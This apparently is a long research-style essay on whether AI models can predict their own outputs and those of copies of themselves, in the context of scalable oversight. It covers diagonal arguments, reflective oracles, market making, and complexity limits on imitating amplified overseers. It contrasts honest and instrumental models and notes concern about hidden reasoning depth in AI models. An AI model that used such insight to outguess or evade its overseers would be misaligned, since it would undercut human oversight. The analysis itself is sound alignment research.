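Neither 1 nor −1 satisfies this equation, so no device weakly infers its own conclusion.

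The result holds even for devices more powerful than any possible computer, and even if someone gives the device the right answer in advance. Wolpert also considers an "overseer demon" that picks the right one of many devices for each question. This doesn't help, because the demon and its devices together form another device, which can't infer its own conclusion either.

But the proof covers only self-prediction in which the forecast and the thing it forecasts are the same output. When a language model uses one run to forecast its answer in another, there are two outputs. The equation Y = −Y doesn't arise unless something connects them, such as a prompt that contains the forecast and tells the model to contradict it.

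### Two copies that try to predict each other

Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. He proves that two distinguishable devices can't weakly infer each other.

Call the devices A and B, and suppose that they could. Then A has a setup that correctly answers "Is B's answer yes?", which guarantees that Y_A = Y_B. B has a setup that correctly answers "Is A's answer no?", which guarantees that Y_B = −Y_A. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in at least one history. In that history,

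Y_A = Y_B = −Y_A,

which is impossible.

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each point, each with its spin up or down. One device selects a row and reports the purple spin, while the other selects a column and reports the yellow spin. To infer the yellow device's answer, the purple device needs, among other things, a row in which the two spins match at every point. The yellow device needs a column in which they differ at every point. The row and the column cross somewhere, and the spins at that point can't both match and differ.

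The theorem allows A to infer B as long as B doesn't also infer A. It also allows copies to reach a consistent outcome when each acts on what it expects the other to do. In the weld-inspection game, each copy inspects only if it expects the other not to, and the outcome is consistent if exactly one inspects. No outcome would be consistent if one copy always matched the other's choice while the other always did the opposite.

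Wolpert points out that no device is distinguishable from itself, since it can't have two different setups in the same history. Having the same weights isn't enough to make two copies one device, so identical copies aren't automatically exempt from the theorem. If someone can give each copy any prompt, whatever the other receives, the copies are distinguishable, and they can't both have a guaranteed way to predict each other's answers.

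If a program always sends both copies the same prompt, the copies are not distinguishable and the theorem doesn't apply. Without randomness, they then always give the same answer, so each one's answer perfectly predicts the other's. But they still don't weakly infer each other, because inferring the other's conclusion is now the same task as inferring their own. When asked "Is the other copy's answer no?", both are wrong whether they say yes or no.

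Copies may escape this problem if their answers can differ. Suppose the program sends them the same question but labels one A and the other B. They could then give matching answers to "Is the other copy's answer yes?" and opposite answers to "Is the other copy's answer no?", and all of these answers would be correct. Wolpert confirms that devices that are not distinguishable can sometimes infer each other.

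He calls a stricter standard strong inference. Device A strongly infers device B if, for any setup of B, A can bring about that setup and correctly answer questions about B's conclusion. This resembles one computer emulating another on any input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

### How simple the failing case can be

Even a predictor that learns from long sequences, as language models do, cannot adapt to a contrarian. Shane Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves this for any computable predictor that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and forecasts the next digit. For each predictor, Legg builds a sequence one digit at a time by running the predictor on the digits so far and adding the opposite of its forecast, so the predictor is wrong about every digit.

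Suppose a predictor forecasts 0 at the start and after that always forecasts a repeat of the last digit. The sequence that makes every forecast wrong is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Most people would spot the pattern at once, and a predictor that always forecasts a change would get every digit right after the first.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence that defeats a predictor exceeds the predictor's own complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program can generate the sequence from the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be roughly that complex itself. Wani and colleagues similarly find that the description of their experiment is longer than the predictor's by at most a constant.

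This complicates the bit counting in Christiano's proposal. An overseer who runs the model and reverses its forecast takes only slightly more bits to describe than the model does, yet the model can never predict her correctly. So the number of bits needed to describe an overseer is a poor measure of how hard she is to predict.

### What the engineer would have to do

If the engineer finds the model's forecast on her desk, she can respond in four ways for each design.

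| Verdict if the note predicts "safe" | Verdict if the note predicts "unsafe" | Which forecast would be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | "Safe" |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | "Unsafe" |
| Safe | Unsafe | Either |
| Unsafe | Safe | Neither |

If the engineer ignores the note and judges the bridge on its merits, her case belongs in one of the top two rows. If she trusts the model completely, it belongs in the third, where any forecast comes true because she follows it. The diagonal argument applies only to the last row, where she always does the opposite of what the model predicts.

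In ordinary training, the engineer never sees the note. Wani and colleagues recommend a similar separation for quantum equipment that analyses its own instructions. They call a design "Gödel-safe" if nothing derived from the description of the current run can affect the result the predictor is forecasting. The equipment may still record its analysis or use it to configure later runs. Likewise, developers can store the model's forecast and compare it with the engineer's verdict afterwards without creating a loop.

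She could still obtain the forecast by giving a current copy the model's own task, but she would then have to announce the opposite to create a loop. Asking three copies about loads, materials and wind doesn't create one. Their reports come from the same weights as the forecast, but they describe the bridge, and she has no reason to contradict them.

A copy with last month's weights would be less useful to a contrary engineer, because the current model could learn that her verdict is always the opposite of the copy's forecast. She also can't defeat two models that make opposite forecasts, since she can only choose "safe" or "unsafe" and one of the models will be right. More generally, Scriven points out that an avoider can be sure of defeating at most one fewer predictor than there are options.

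A contrarian would also create a contradiction in HCH, the idealised tree of simulated humans. Suppose the human always asks a copy the question they received and then gives the opposite of its answer. HCH's answer would have to be its own opposite, so no such tree could exist. Requiring each person to pass down a smaller question prevents this loop.

Even where the diagonal argument applies, it proves only that the predictor fails on at least one case. Wani and colleagues describe their result as a worst-case limit and note that a predictor may still be accurate on the vast majority of ordinary tasks. Wolpert similarly argues that although no device can infer everything, for any particular quantity there is a device that infers it. A model could therefore predict the engineer's verdict on every bridge in its training data and fail only on a case that nobody ever gives it, so training would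 not penalise the failure.

A contrary engineer, who reverses whatever the model answers, wouldn't favour honesty either. If the bridge is sound and the model answers "safe", she would label it "unsafe", and training would penalise the intended model as much as the instrumental one. Her labels would also contain no independent information about the bridge. She can favour honesty only if she tries to judge the bridge correctly and something other than contrariness makes her verdicts hard to predict.

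## Can a model make consistent probabilistic predictions about itself?

The contrary engineer falsifies any note that reads only "safe" or "unsafe". But a language model's forecast is a probability, and some probabilities can remain correct even after she has read them. A forecast is consistent if the chance that she says "safe" after reading the note equals the probability on it.

### Odds that survive being read

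Suppose the overseer says "safe" exactly when the note gives that verdict a probability below 50%. If the note gives 30%, she is certain to say "safe", so the forecast is too low. If it gives 80%, she is certain to say "unsafe", so the forecast is too high. A forecast of 50% also fails, because it isn't below the threshold, so she says "unsafe". Probabilities alone therefore don't remove the contradiction, but letting her toss a fair coin when the note gives exactly 50% does, because that forecast is then correct.

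To see why the coin matters, let R(q) be the chance that she says "safe" after reading the forecast q. The forecast is consistent if R(q) = q. If R is continuous, meaning that her chance never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, a consistent forecast always exists. The difference R(q) − q can't be negative when q is 0 or positive when q is 1, so it must be zero for some q from 0 to 1. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For example, a milder contrarian might say "safe" 90% of the time if the forecast is 0%, with the chance falling linearly to 30% if the forecast is 100%. Then R(q) = 0.9 − 0.6q, and the consistent forecast is 56.25%.

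The strict contrarian's R jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to her. Letting her randomise at that point fills the gap by making every chance from 0 to 1 an allowed response to a forecast of 50%. For rules that allow a set of responses, a closed graph, also called upper semicontinuity, takes the place of continuity. This means that if a sequence of forecasts approaches q, and allowed responses to them approach r, then r must be an allowed response to q. Forecasts just below one half lead to a chance of 1 and those just above it lead to 0, so both must be allowed at one half. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent forecast if the rule has a closed graph, each forecast has at least one allowed response, and everything between two allowed responses is also allowed.

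A consistent forecast can exist but be hard to find. Suppose the engineer's chance of saying "safe" is 100% for forecasts up to 49%, then falls steadily to 0% at 51%. A forecast of 50% is consistent. But if developers start at 40% and keep replacing the forecast with the frequency they observe, it goes to 100%, then 0%, and keeps alternating between the two. A better method is to halve the range of candidates each time, raising the forecast when it is below the observed frequency and lowering it when it is above. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, although each one requires enough verdicts to estimate a frequency.

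Consistency also doesn't make the engineer easy to predict. A forecast of 50% incurs a logarithmic training penalty of one bit per verdict. If she is the strict contrarian with the coin, no forecast on the note can achieve a lower penalty. For example, if the note gives "safe" a probability of 49%, she is certain to say "safe", and the penalty is 1.03 bits.

### Three copies that follow their own forecast

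Now suppose the overseer is a panel of three copies that take a majority vote on the bridge. Each copy predicts the probability p that the panel will say "safe", and then votes "safe" with that same probability, independently of the others. The chance that all three vote "safe" is p³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p). Together these make 3p² − 2p³, so a consistent forecast must satisfy

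p = 3p² − 2p³.

This rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, which has three solutions: 0, 1/2 and 1.

The forecasts 0 and 1 are stable after a small error, but 1/2 is not. Suppose the copies start with a forecast of 0.55 and replace it after each round with the panel's true odds. Their forecasts become 0.575, 0.611, 0.664, 0.737, 0.829, 0.923, 0.983 and 0.999. If they start at 0.45, the forecasts fall towards 0 in the same way. This happens because the panel's true odds are 3p² − 2p³, which has slope 6p − 6p². At 1/2 the slope is 1.5, so each round multiplies a small error by about 1.5. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small errors quickly disappear.

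None of this depends on the bridge. A panel that always approves is as consistent as one that always rejects, and a model that correctly predicted either would have a perfect record. Three candidates are consistent, so the predictor needs other information, such as the panel's past votes, to choose among them.

Copies that also studied the drawings would have some of that information. Suppose the drawings alone would make each copy vote "safe" with probability 0.6. If each copy gives equal weight to the drawings and to the forecast for the panel, it votes "safe" with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, and the only consistent forecast is about 0.76. If it gives 90% of the weight to the forecast, there are again three consistent forecasts, at about 0.02, 0.46 and 0.99, and the middle one is unstable. The panel can then end up almost certain to reject, even though each copy's reading of the drawings favours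 approval. In this example, there can be more than one consistent forecast only when the forecast gets more than two thirds of the weight, because below that level the slope is always less than 1.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Programs that consult predictions of their own behaviour can avoid contradiction in the same way as the engineer with the coin. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine a device, called an oracle, that programs can question about other programs. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" M can toss coins, and it can put questions to the same oracle. For a program that is certain to finish and return 0 or 1, the rule is:

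- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

An oracle is reflective if it obeys this rule for every such question. Its random answers are independent, even when a program repeats a question.

Suppose the contrarian program asks whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong, so it must answer at random. The rule allows random answers only if the program's probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle says yes half the time. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 1/2, the oracle would say yes 10% of the time and the program would return 1 the other 90%.

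A program could repeat the question 1,001 times and do the opposite of the majority answer. This doesn't help, because answers with even odds still make the program return 1 exactly half the time. By varying p, a program can also estimate its own probability of returning 1 to any desired precision. But it can't determine the exact value, because the answers become random when p equals that value.

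Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists using two lists. One gives the oracle's chance of answering yes to each question, and the other gives each program's chance of returning 1. The second list determines which answers the rule allows, and the answers determine what the programs do, one step of computation at a time. A pair of lists that satisfies both constraints is a fixed point. Both lists are infinitely long, so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem's closed-graph condition holds because the rule lets the oracle answer yes with any chance when the program's chance of returning 1 equals p.

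Oracles of this kind are closely tied to Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues consider players that each use the oracle to find out which of two actions has the higher expected payoff. They prove that such players always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

In the weld-inspection game, suppose sound welds give each copy a payoff of 1 and inspecting them lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.25. A copy that inspects gets 0.75 for certain. A copy that doesn't inspect gets 1 if the other does and 0 if not. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one copy inspects, and a third in which each inspects with probability 0.75 and nobody inspects one time in sixteen. Each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so a predictor can't learn from the existence proof which equilibrium the copies will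 play, just as the equation for the panel of three didn't determine a single forecast.

### What a reflective oracle costs

The oracle's answers can be computed for a limited set of questions. Suppose there are n questions, each about a program that consults the oracle at most B times and asks only questions from the set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem into a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of this game also gives suitable odds for the oracle. Ten questions about programs that each consult the oracle up to three times require 70 players. The theorem puts no limit on how long it takes to find the equilibrium.

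No computer can run a reflective oracle for all questions. If it could, a program could calculate the oracle's odds for a question about itself, instead of asking the oracle, and then use the diagonal argument to make those odds wrong. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce provisional answers that eventually come as close as desired to the correct ones, but nobody can tell when they are close enough.

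The algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it assigns probabilities to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^−k, and runs the programs for k steps to check for contradictions. If it can't extend its earlier choices acceptably, it goes back and changes them. Stage k has (2^k + 1)^k possible assignments, which is more than 10^30 at stage 10, although the search needn't try them all.

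### Learning to predict an equal

Reflective oracles also solved an older problem about players who have to learn each other's strategies. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy an opponent might use and updates these probabilities during the game. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that each player initially gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

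The requirement is hard to meet because a player's best strategy is often one that its opponents never considered. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until a particular round, or until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so both players can hold accurate beliefs. If they also consider an opponent that copies their last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they considered. Adding it would change the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best reply, and so on.

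Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it considers, so two equally powerful players would each be too complicated for the other to consider. This resembles Christiano's intuition that a model can't easily represent another model of its own size.

Their solution gives all the players the same reflective oracle. With its help, programs can carry out every computable strategy, as well as the best replies of Bayesian players who expect strategies of this kind. Each player can therefore have accurate beliefs about another player as capable as itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper had not stated or proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem quite correctly. The 2025 team, which included two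 of the 2016 paper's three authors, supplied a corrected proof.

In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Any predictable player loses. Bayesian players who know the game and care mostly about the next round come close to choosing heads and tails with equal probability. Each learns to predict the other's probabilities but still can't predict the other's next move.

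If the players don't know the game, correct predictions may not lead to an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe a player who keeps repeating heads, heads, tails against one who always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win more by changing strategy, but it may never try if it starts with a strong enough belief that any change would be disastrous. Both players can then predict every round correctly, even though the second is wrong about what would happen if it changed strategy.

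Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to build an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and that has consistent beliefs about what it will do. They think a single agent can reasonably use one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings, but they find it hard to justify assuming that separate players all share the same oracle. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

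Shared weights can make copies of a language model agree, but they don't guarantee that the copies' predictions are correct, as a reflective oracle would.

### Agents that include themselves in their predictions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal learning agent that predicts a single sequence containing both its observations and its own actions. The agent considers many possible universes, each a program that includes the agent itself, and gives simpler programs a higher starting probability. In the usual theory, the agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions but treats its own choices as coming from outside that world.

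The theory's central predictor is a reflective universal inductor. It combines the predictions of every program in a very large class, including programs that query the inductor itself. As with reflective oracles, each query tests whether the probability of some next symbol is greater than p, and the answer may be random only if that probability equals p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists and that its predictions become accurate in any universe that belongs to the class. They don't know whether it is unique, so two inductors with the same starting probabilities might make different predictions, even though each is consistent with itself.

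In this theory, a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because one description can serve for both similar agents. The inductor therefore predicts that similar agents will behave similarly, so its own choices are evidence about what its copies will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can justify cooperating because it predicts that the copy will make the same choice.

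The theory also limits the penalty, in bits, for learning to predict copies. Meulemans and colleagues study a related predictor built on reflective oracles and compare it with one that already knew the true universe. They show that its total extra penalty over the whole sequence is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for that universe. If the program already describes one copy, adding three more requires little beyond their prompts and the way they are connected. For this ideal predictor, learning an overseer with copies need not take many more bits than learning a human alone, which supports Christiano's later doubts about relying on description length.

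No real model is this predictor, because the agents in the theory are not computable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth. They also point out that all the agents need the same oracle, which gives them a kind of "precomputed consistency". The oracle supplies the fixed point, so the agents don't have to find it. A language model predicting its peers without such an oracle would have to find the fixed point itself or learn it from examples.

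### Prices that predict themselves

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) achieves something similar with an algorithm that a computer can run. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a prediction market, in which a share pays a dollar if a statement is true and its price is the statement's probability. The main condition on these prices is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that even statements that no proof can settle may have prices above zero.

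Since the algorithm calculates the prices, claims about them are also mathematical statements that the market can price, such as "today's price of statement A is between 0.4 and 0.6". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, over time, the market's prices for such claims approach 1 on days when the price of A is clearly inside the range, and 0 on days when it is clearly outside. This guarantee does not cover days when the price of A is very close to 0.4 or 0.6.

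Suppose that each day traders can bet on a new statement, "Today's price of this statement is below 0.9," by trading shares that pay a dollar if it is true. If the price were clearly below 0.9, the statement would be true, and traders could profit by buying. If the price were clearly above 0.9, the statement would be false, and they could profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 0.9 as the days pass. A reflective oracle gives the same answer for a threshold of 0.9, but the market doesn't have to randomize. Each day's price is a definite number, so each statement is either true or false, but the price is so close to 0.9 that efficient traders can't reliably profit by betting on which side of it the price will fall.

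Each trader's orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a trader can't switch from buying everything to selling everything at an exact threshold. This ensures that suitable prices exist each day, and the algorithm searches through possible values until it finds a close enough approximation. The method is computable but far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees describe the market's long-run behavior and don't establish how accurate its predictions about itself will be on any particular day.

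### Predicting a human who listens to the model

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposes making fixed points part of training. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of a procedure. A second model writes arguments meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction.

Suppose the first model predicts a 90% chance that the engineer will finally approve the bridge. The second model then shows her a survey of the riverbed, and she lowers her estimate of the chance that the bridge is safe to 20%. Next time, the first model should predict that she will see the survey, and lower its forecast. If training succeeds, the forecast settles at a fixed point of the engineer's beliefs under argument, meaning that no argument available to the second model can overturn it.

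The predictor may also inform the person it is predicting. If the engineer asks it the original question and trusts the reply, every forecast comes true, so training rewards good and bad forecasts alike. She can avoid this by asking only smaller questions. For example, to total a long list of loads, she can ask for the total of each half, add the two, and compare the sum with the model's answer for the whole list. The model's answers for the halves depend on shorter lists, down to lists with a single load, which she can check herself. If she can be shown a mistake at each level, the only consistent answer is the correct total. As in HCH, making the questions smaller prevents forecasts from coming true just because she trusts them.

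A judgment about a bridge is harder to check this way. If neither model finds the problem with the riverbed, or the engineer can't understand the explanation, she may hear every argument and still wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe. The predicting model has the same task as an instrumental model. The scheme relies on the arguments to bring her final opinion closer to the truth, and doesn't need her to be hard to predict. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) proposes market making for groups of language models, and describes the goal as an equilibrium of incentives instead of a contest of persuasion.

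### How much difficulty equilibria add

Christiano hoped that a model would find it harder to work out an equilibrium among its peers than to predict a person. The theory gives this some support. Equally powerful players can predict each other consistently, but in the general proofs they need an oracle that no computer can run, and even in small games the equilibrium still has to be found.

A model in training may not need to work out the equilibrium, because its labels come from copies that have already acted and it can observe which equilibrium they reached. If the copy labelled A has inspected the welds in every earlier case, the model can predict that it will do so again without working out why. The model may still have to work out the equilibrium if the copies change at every training step, or if a new case puts them in a different game.

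The choice between equilibria can add bits to Christiano's table, but probably not many. Choosing between two equally likely equilibria takes one bit. To supply all 1,000 extra bits, the overseer's copies would have to make about 1,000 such choices with no common pattern, and the model would have to learn each one separately. Copies with the same weights are likely to share habits, such as leaving the inspection to whichever copy comes first in the prompt, and one short rule like this could determine all 1,000 choices.

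When the copies randomise, the extra difficulty of predicting them doesn't usefully separate the two kinds of model. If each copy inspects with probability 0.75, an instrumental model can learn that number and do as well as any predictor that can't see the random draws. More computing power or a better understanding of its peers wouldn't improve its predictions.

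## How much computation does it take to predict many copies of oneself?

Christiano's later case for copies rests on computation time, because developers can spend far more on producing a label than the model can spend on predicting it. Simple counting makes the gap look enormous. Suppose the engineer gives a design to one copy, which puts smaller questions to three other copies. Each of those asks three more, and so on until the tree reaches four levels below the top. The tree then contains

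1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

runs of the model. An imitator that answers directly makes one run. Each further level roughly triples the overseer's total, so a tree with nine levels below the top needs 29,524.

The gap is even wider when measured in forward passes. If each copy writes 1,000 tokens, the tree takes 121,000 forward passes, while a model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" in a single token takes one. Many of the tree's passes can run in parallel, because the 81 copies at the bottom don't depend on one another's output. But a path from the top to the bottom includes five copies, so up to 5,000 passes must run in sequence.

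An imitator that answers in one pass therefore can't simulate the tree step by step. If developers let it write 121,000 tokens, it could work through every copy's part itself. With fewer tokens it would need a shortcut, and we can't tell from the number of runs whether one exists.

### Trees that collapse

Suppose the tree has to find the total weight of 81 loads on the deck. Each copy at the bottom reads one load, and each copy above adds three numbers. The tree uses 121 runs, but a pocket calculator can find the same total with 80 additions. Copies can also duplicate each other's work. If all 81 copies at the bottom have to work out the strength of the same grade of steel, a predictor has to work it out only once.

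More copies can even make a verdict easier to predict. Suppose the overseer takes a majority vote of independent copies, each of which votes "safe" with probability 0.6. A prediction that a single copy will vote "safe" is right 60% of the time. The same prediction about the majority of 121 copies is right almost 99% of the time, because the random differences between the copies mostly cancel out.

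### A proof that some computations have no large shortcut

Other computations need most of the time they take, and this can be proved without relying on any conjecture. The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to 1965 work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), where n is the length of the input. For all the usual limits, if g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in about g(n) steps but no program solves in f(n) steps, or in any fixed multiple of f(n). For example, some problem can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n².

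The proof gives the contrarian program a time limit. This example uses limits of n² and n³ steps, where n is the length of the input. The contrarian program, D, receives the text of another program, M, followed by a string of zeros that makes the input longer. D runs M on this same input for up to n³ steps and returns the opposite of M's answer, or "no" if M hasn't finished by then. D's answers define a yes-or-no problem, which D solves in about n³ steps.

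Suppose that a faster program, F, solves the same problem in n² steps, and that D is given the text of F. Running F step by step adds overhead, so D needs about n² × log n steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on F. With enough zeros, n is so large that n³ exceeds this total, and D has time to finish running F and return the opposite answer. F is therefore wrong about that input and doesn't solve the problem.

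This gives Christiano's argument less support than it may seem to. The theorem compares rates of growth, so it doesn't cover a fixed ratio such as 121 to 1. Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can usually run faster by any constant factor by packing several symbols into one. The theorem applies only if the tree grows with the question. If the tree gains a level whenever the length n of the drawings doubles, the number of runs grows as about n^1.6.

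The hard problem is also artificial. As with the contrarian program, the proof guarantees a failure only on inputs built from the predictor's own text. It doesn't show that the predictor would fail on an input such as drawings of a bridge.

Training weakens the guarantee further. The theorem assumes that one program handles inputs of every length, with no outside help. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Fortnow, 2025) compares a network's weights to advice computed before the question arrives, using a lot of computation. Suppose an overseer's verdict depends on ten yes-or-no features of a bridge. Developers could run the 121-copy tree on each of the 1,024 possible combinations and store the verdicts in a table. This would take 123,904 runs, but each prediction afterward would take a single lookup, however long the tree took to run. With 100 features, there are about 10^30 combinations,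 too many to store in a table, so the model has to find a pattern in the verdicts it sees.

### What fits into one forward pass

A forward pass sends data through a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists compare this to a circuit of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Fortnow describes TC⁰ as a rough theoretical model of neural networks. These circuits can add long lists of numbers, multiply, sort and count votes, so one forward pass can in principle handle both the tree that adds 81 loads and the panel of 121 voters.

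Keeping track of a changing situation is harder. Suppose five crates stand in a row, workers make 81 swaps, each between two crates, and we want to know where each crate ends up. Following the swaps in order takes 81 steps. Most complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers can solve this problem for every number of swaps. If one could, TC⁰ would contain every problem in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

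But a network can combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement instead of following them in order, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. If it combines them in pairs, 81 swaps take seven rounds and a million take 20. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can solve a broad class of such tracking problems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. With the same growth in depth, they can also determine whether a path connects two points in a network of links. Under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve either kind of problem for all input lengths. The paper also finds that adding depth provides this ability more efficiently than adding width or written reasoning.

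This result suggests that a tree's depth alone won't prevent a network from imitating it. The 121-copy tree could solve the crate problem by giving each copy at the bottom one swap and having each copy above combine three rearrangements. A network with dozens of layers has enough depth to do the same few rounds of combining.

The shortcut works because five crates have only 120 possible arrangements, so it is easy to describe what a block of swaps does to each one. In an investigation, by contrast, one copy might read a survey of the riverbed and write a report, a second might read the report and decide which test to order, and a third might interpret the result. To combine the last two steps in advance, the imitator would have to know what they would do with every report the first copy might write, and there are far too many possible reports to list. If each step also needs the full depth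 of the network, nobody has a general method for fitting all three into one pass.

Written reasoning removes the depth limit, because each written token carries the last layer's result back to the first layer for another round of computation. In an earlier paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve tracking problems like the crates. If it can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. An overseer therefore keeps its advantage in depth only while developers limit how much the imitator writes, through a fixed cap or a penalty on computation time.

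### How little anyone has proved

Researchers conjecture that fixed-depth networks can't track the crates, but they have proved far less in this area than they believe. In 2025, Fortnow pointed out that nobody could even rule out the possibility that TC⁰ circuits, with different weights for each input length, solve every problem in NEXP. That class includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) went through the hundreds of open problems that OpenAI's AI had just solved, and these did not include proving that some problem in NEXP needs more than polynomial-size circuits.

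The known lower bounds are modest. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, from November 2026, proves that for a simple, explicit kind of problem, arbitrary circuits need at least on the order of N × (log N)^η gates for inputs of length N, where η is some number greater than zero. For an input of a million bits, log N is about 20, so even if η were 1, the bound would be only about 20 times the input length, ignoring constants. A forward pass of a large model uses far more operations than that.

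A stronger result, which also covers typical inputs, holds for very shallow networks. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR*, constructs a problem on which two-layer threshold circuits do hardly better than chance unless their number of connections grows almost as fast as n³. Christiano's argument would need a theorem of this kind, which rules out good guesses as well as perfect answers. But this theorem covers only two layers, and the problem takes exponential time to solve even with help that no real overseer has.

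A tree of copies can also search. Suppose the engineer asks whether the bridge would collapse if one part failed. The load shifts, another part may fail, and the load shifts again. If each copy considers three possible next failures, four levels cover 81 sequences. A sequence that ends in collapse is easy to check once someone points it out, but finding it may take a long search. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with easily checked solutions also has an efficient method for finding them. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*.

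Researchers used to fill such gaps with stronger assumptions. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that the logic problem 3-SAT has no algorithm much faster than exponential. OpenAI's AI found one in October 2026, as Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the hypothesis can no longer support a claim that copies are hard to predict. In the same month, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used an idea from an Anthropic model to refute another popular conjecture, that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps. Aaronson gives their bound as n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% before any overhead, so refuting a conjecture doesn't always produce a useful shortcut.

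Matrix multiplication shows how large a shortcut can be. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. OpenAI's AI found a method that needs about n^2.25, and in November it proved that any method built from ordinary arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. When n is 1,000, the new method reduces the count from a billion operations to about 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors that may be very large. Gasarch notes that nobody has proved a matching limit for circuits that work on individual bits. People had multiplied matrices for well over a century before anyone learned how far the count could be reduced, and a tree of language models answering questions about bridges has far less structure to reason about.

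### The depth of current models

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures roughly how long a chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as written reasoning. In models with public weights, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. By design, the measure doesn't change with ordinary reinforcement learning or with distillation, which trains a model to directly produce the answer that a longer or larger process reached. Training on the verdicts of an amplified overseer can therefore teach a model new shortcuts but doesn't give it a longer chain of hidden steps.

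Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a language model whose depth isn't fixed, because it repeats a block of layers as many times as its users choose. In September 2026, reports that OpenAI's Astra reuses layers this way alarmed safety researchers because more of the reasoning would be hidden, as Fortune (2026) and others pointed out. Raschka explains that the repeated layers add hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation in its most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to IT之家's translation in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026).

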